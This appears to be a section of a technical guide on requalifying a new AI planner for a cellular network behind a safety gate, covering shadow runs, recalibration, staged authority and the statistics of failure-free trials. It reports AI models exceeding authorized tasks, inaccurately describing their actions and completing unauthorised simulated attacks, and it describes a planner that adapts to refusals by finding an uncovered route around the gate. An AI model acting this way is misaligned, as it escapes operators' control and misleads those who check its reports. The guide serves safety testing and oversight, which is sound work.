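The newest model may also be worse at respecting limits. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped a launch planned for October 2026 after internal tests. GPT-6.1 Astra tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and in some tests it inaccurately described what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less inclined to stop short. It sometimes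 turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

These reports don't give failure rates, but the UK's AI Security Institute measured some for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests, and the institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

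A persistent planner is useful when a meter is slow to respond, but after a refusal it might try lowering A's transmit power instead. The operator therefore needs to test both the new planner's first proposals and what it does after the gate refuses one.

### A requalification procedure

The old planner stays in charge of the cells during the first four steps.

The operator first replays the old planner's recorded proposals through the gate to check whether anyone has changed the gate by accident. The operator then gives the new planner the recorded situations and has it make its own proposals. These situations should include rare hazards, such as a stuck meter, and messages with planted instructions like those in the AuthGuard-R tests. A recording is useful only up to the first decision on which the two planners differ, because it doesn't contain the network's response to the new plan. Testing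 beyond that point requires a simulator.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for upgrades to a robot's skills that also suit a change of planner. The measures include how many action sequences still work after the upgrade and how often the operator has to go back to the old version.

**2. Run the new planner without release.** In this step, often called a shadow run, the new planner receives live readings and sends its proposals to the gate, which releases none of them. The operator learns how many proposals are unsafe, what kinds of error they contain and how many the gate refuses.

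*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested a similar step for upgrades to robot software. Without shadow runs, more unsafe upgrades went live, but task success hardly changed, so monitoring task success alone would have done little to expose the problem. However, shadow runs don't test how the new planner handles the results of its own actions or how the second agent reacts to its plans.

**3. Recalibrate.** The operator collects new cases for every threshold that depends on the planner's proposals. The load records can show what would probably have happened under a plan that the gate never released, as they do for refused plans. The operator should set aside some of the new cases for a final test.

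If old cases are scarce but the types of error are the same, the operator can combine old and new data. The old records give the gate's miss rate for each type of error, and the shadow run shows how common each type is now. In the stuck-meter example, the gate misses 50% of stuck meters and no oversized moves. With the new 40:60 mix, that gives the 20% overall miss rate.

**4. Refusals and retries.** In a simulator, the operator refuses some good plans on purpose, sends outdated version numbers and lets some requests time out. The operator should record whether the planner repairs the plan, repeats it, gives up or looks for another route, and should compare the planner's account of its actions with the log.

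In ContractBench, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 stopped after one or two failed attempts, while the 9-billion-parameter version waited and tried other methods. Wang and colleagues also let GPT-5.1 retry 42 failed runs. It succeeded in six without a hint, eight with the correct reason for the failure and five with a wrong reason. These differences are too small to show that the correct reason helped. In one run, telling the agent it had sent too many requests made it retry even more aggressively.

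**5. The operator should widen the new planner's authority in steps.** At first, the planner might move at most 5 units, with an engineer approving each move. Later it could move 10 units on its own, and after that it could put A to sleep. The operator should decide beforehand what result each step requires. Unsafe proposals are a better measure than unsafe commits, because they are more common and give an earlier warning.

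The gate has to keep monitoring the new planner after the last step. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, removing the monitoring of upgrades already in use did more damage than removing any other safeguard. The operator also needs a way to switch back to the old planner and a plan for commitments still in force. If A is asleep under the new planner's plan when the operator switches back, the old planner or the wake-up program must be able to read that plan and end it safely.

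### What 300 trials without a failure establish

If the new planner gets through 300 independent trials without an unsafe commit, the operator can rule out only rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, because at a true rate of 1% such a run would still have a probability of 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The general limit for *n* trials without a failure is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

A planner that commits 30 plans a night with a true failure rate of 1% would make an unsafe commit about every three nights. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

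The 300 trials are also weaker evidence about the gate alone than about the planner and gate together. If 2% of the proposals were unsafe, the gate had to catch only six, and catching all six is compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%. That uncertainty matters a great deal if the next planner makes ten times as many unsafe proposals. It is therefore worth testing the gate on several hundred deliberately unsafe plans of as many types as possible.

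Resubmissions don't count as new trials. If the planner submitted 75 requests four times each, the 300 submissions include at most 75 independent cases, and the limit is about 4%.

The calculation fails altogether if the planner adapts to the gate, because it assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that earlier trials don't affect later ones. Suppose the contract covers the transfer command but not the rule for handing calls over. A planner with a memory might send 300 oversized transfers, all of which the gate refuses, and then discover that changing the handover rule has the same effect. Every attempt after that would succeed, and the first 300 trials, with no unsafe commits, would not have revealed the risk.

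Chepuri and Srivastava's rewritten attacks show a milder version of the problem. Against Haiku, rewriting the text raised the number of successful attacks only from 11 to 12, but two types of attack that had never worked with fixed text sometimes succeeded. Against Qwen, the number fell. A planner's average failure rate can therefore stay the same while its failures move to a part of the contract that the earlier trials never tested.

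The 300 trials support the 1% limit only if the operator fixes the model version and settings, clears the planner's memory before each trial, and draws the cases from the conditions expected in use. If the planner will keep its memory in service, the operator should also run long sessions in which the planner can learn from refusals, and count each session as one trial. An agent that works for a month between resets would take 25 years to complete 300 such sessions in real time, so most would have to run in a simulator.
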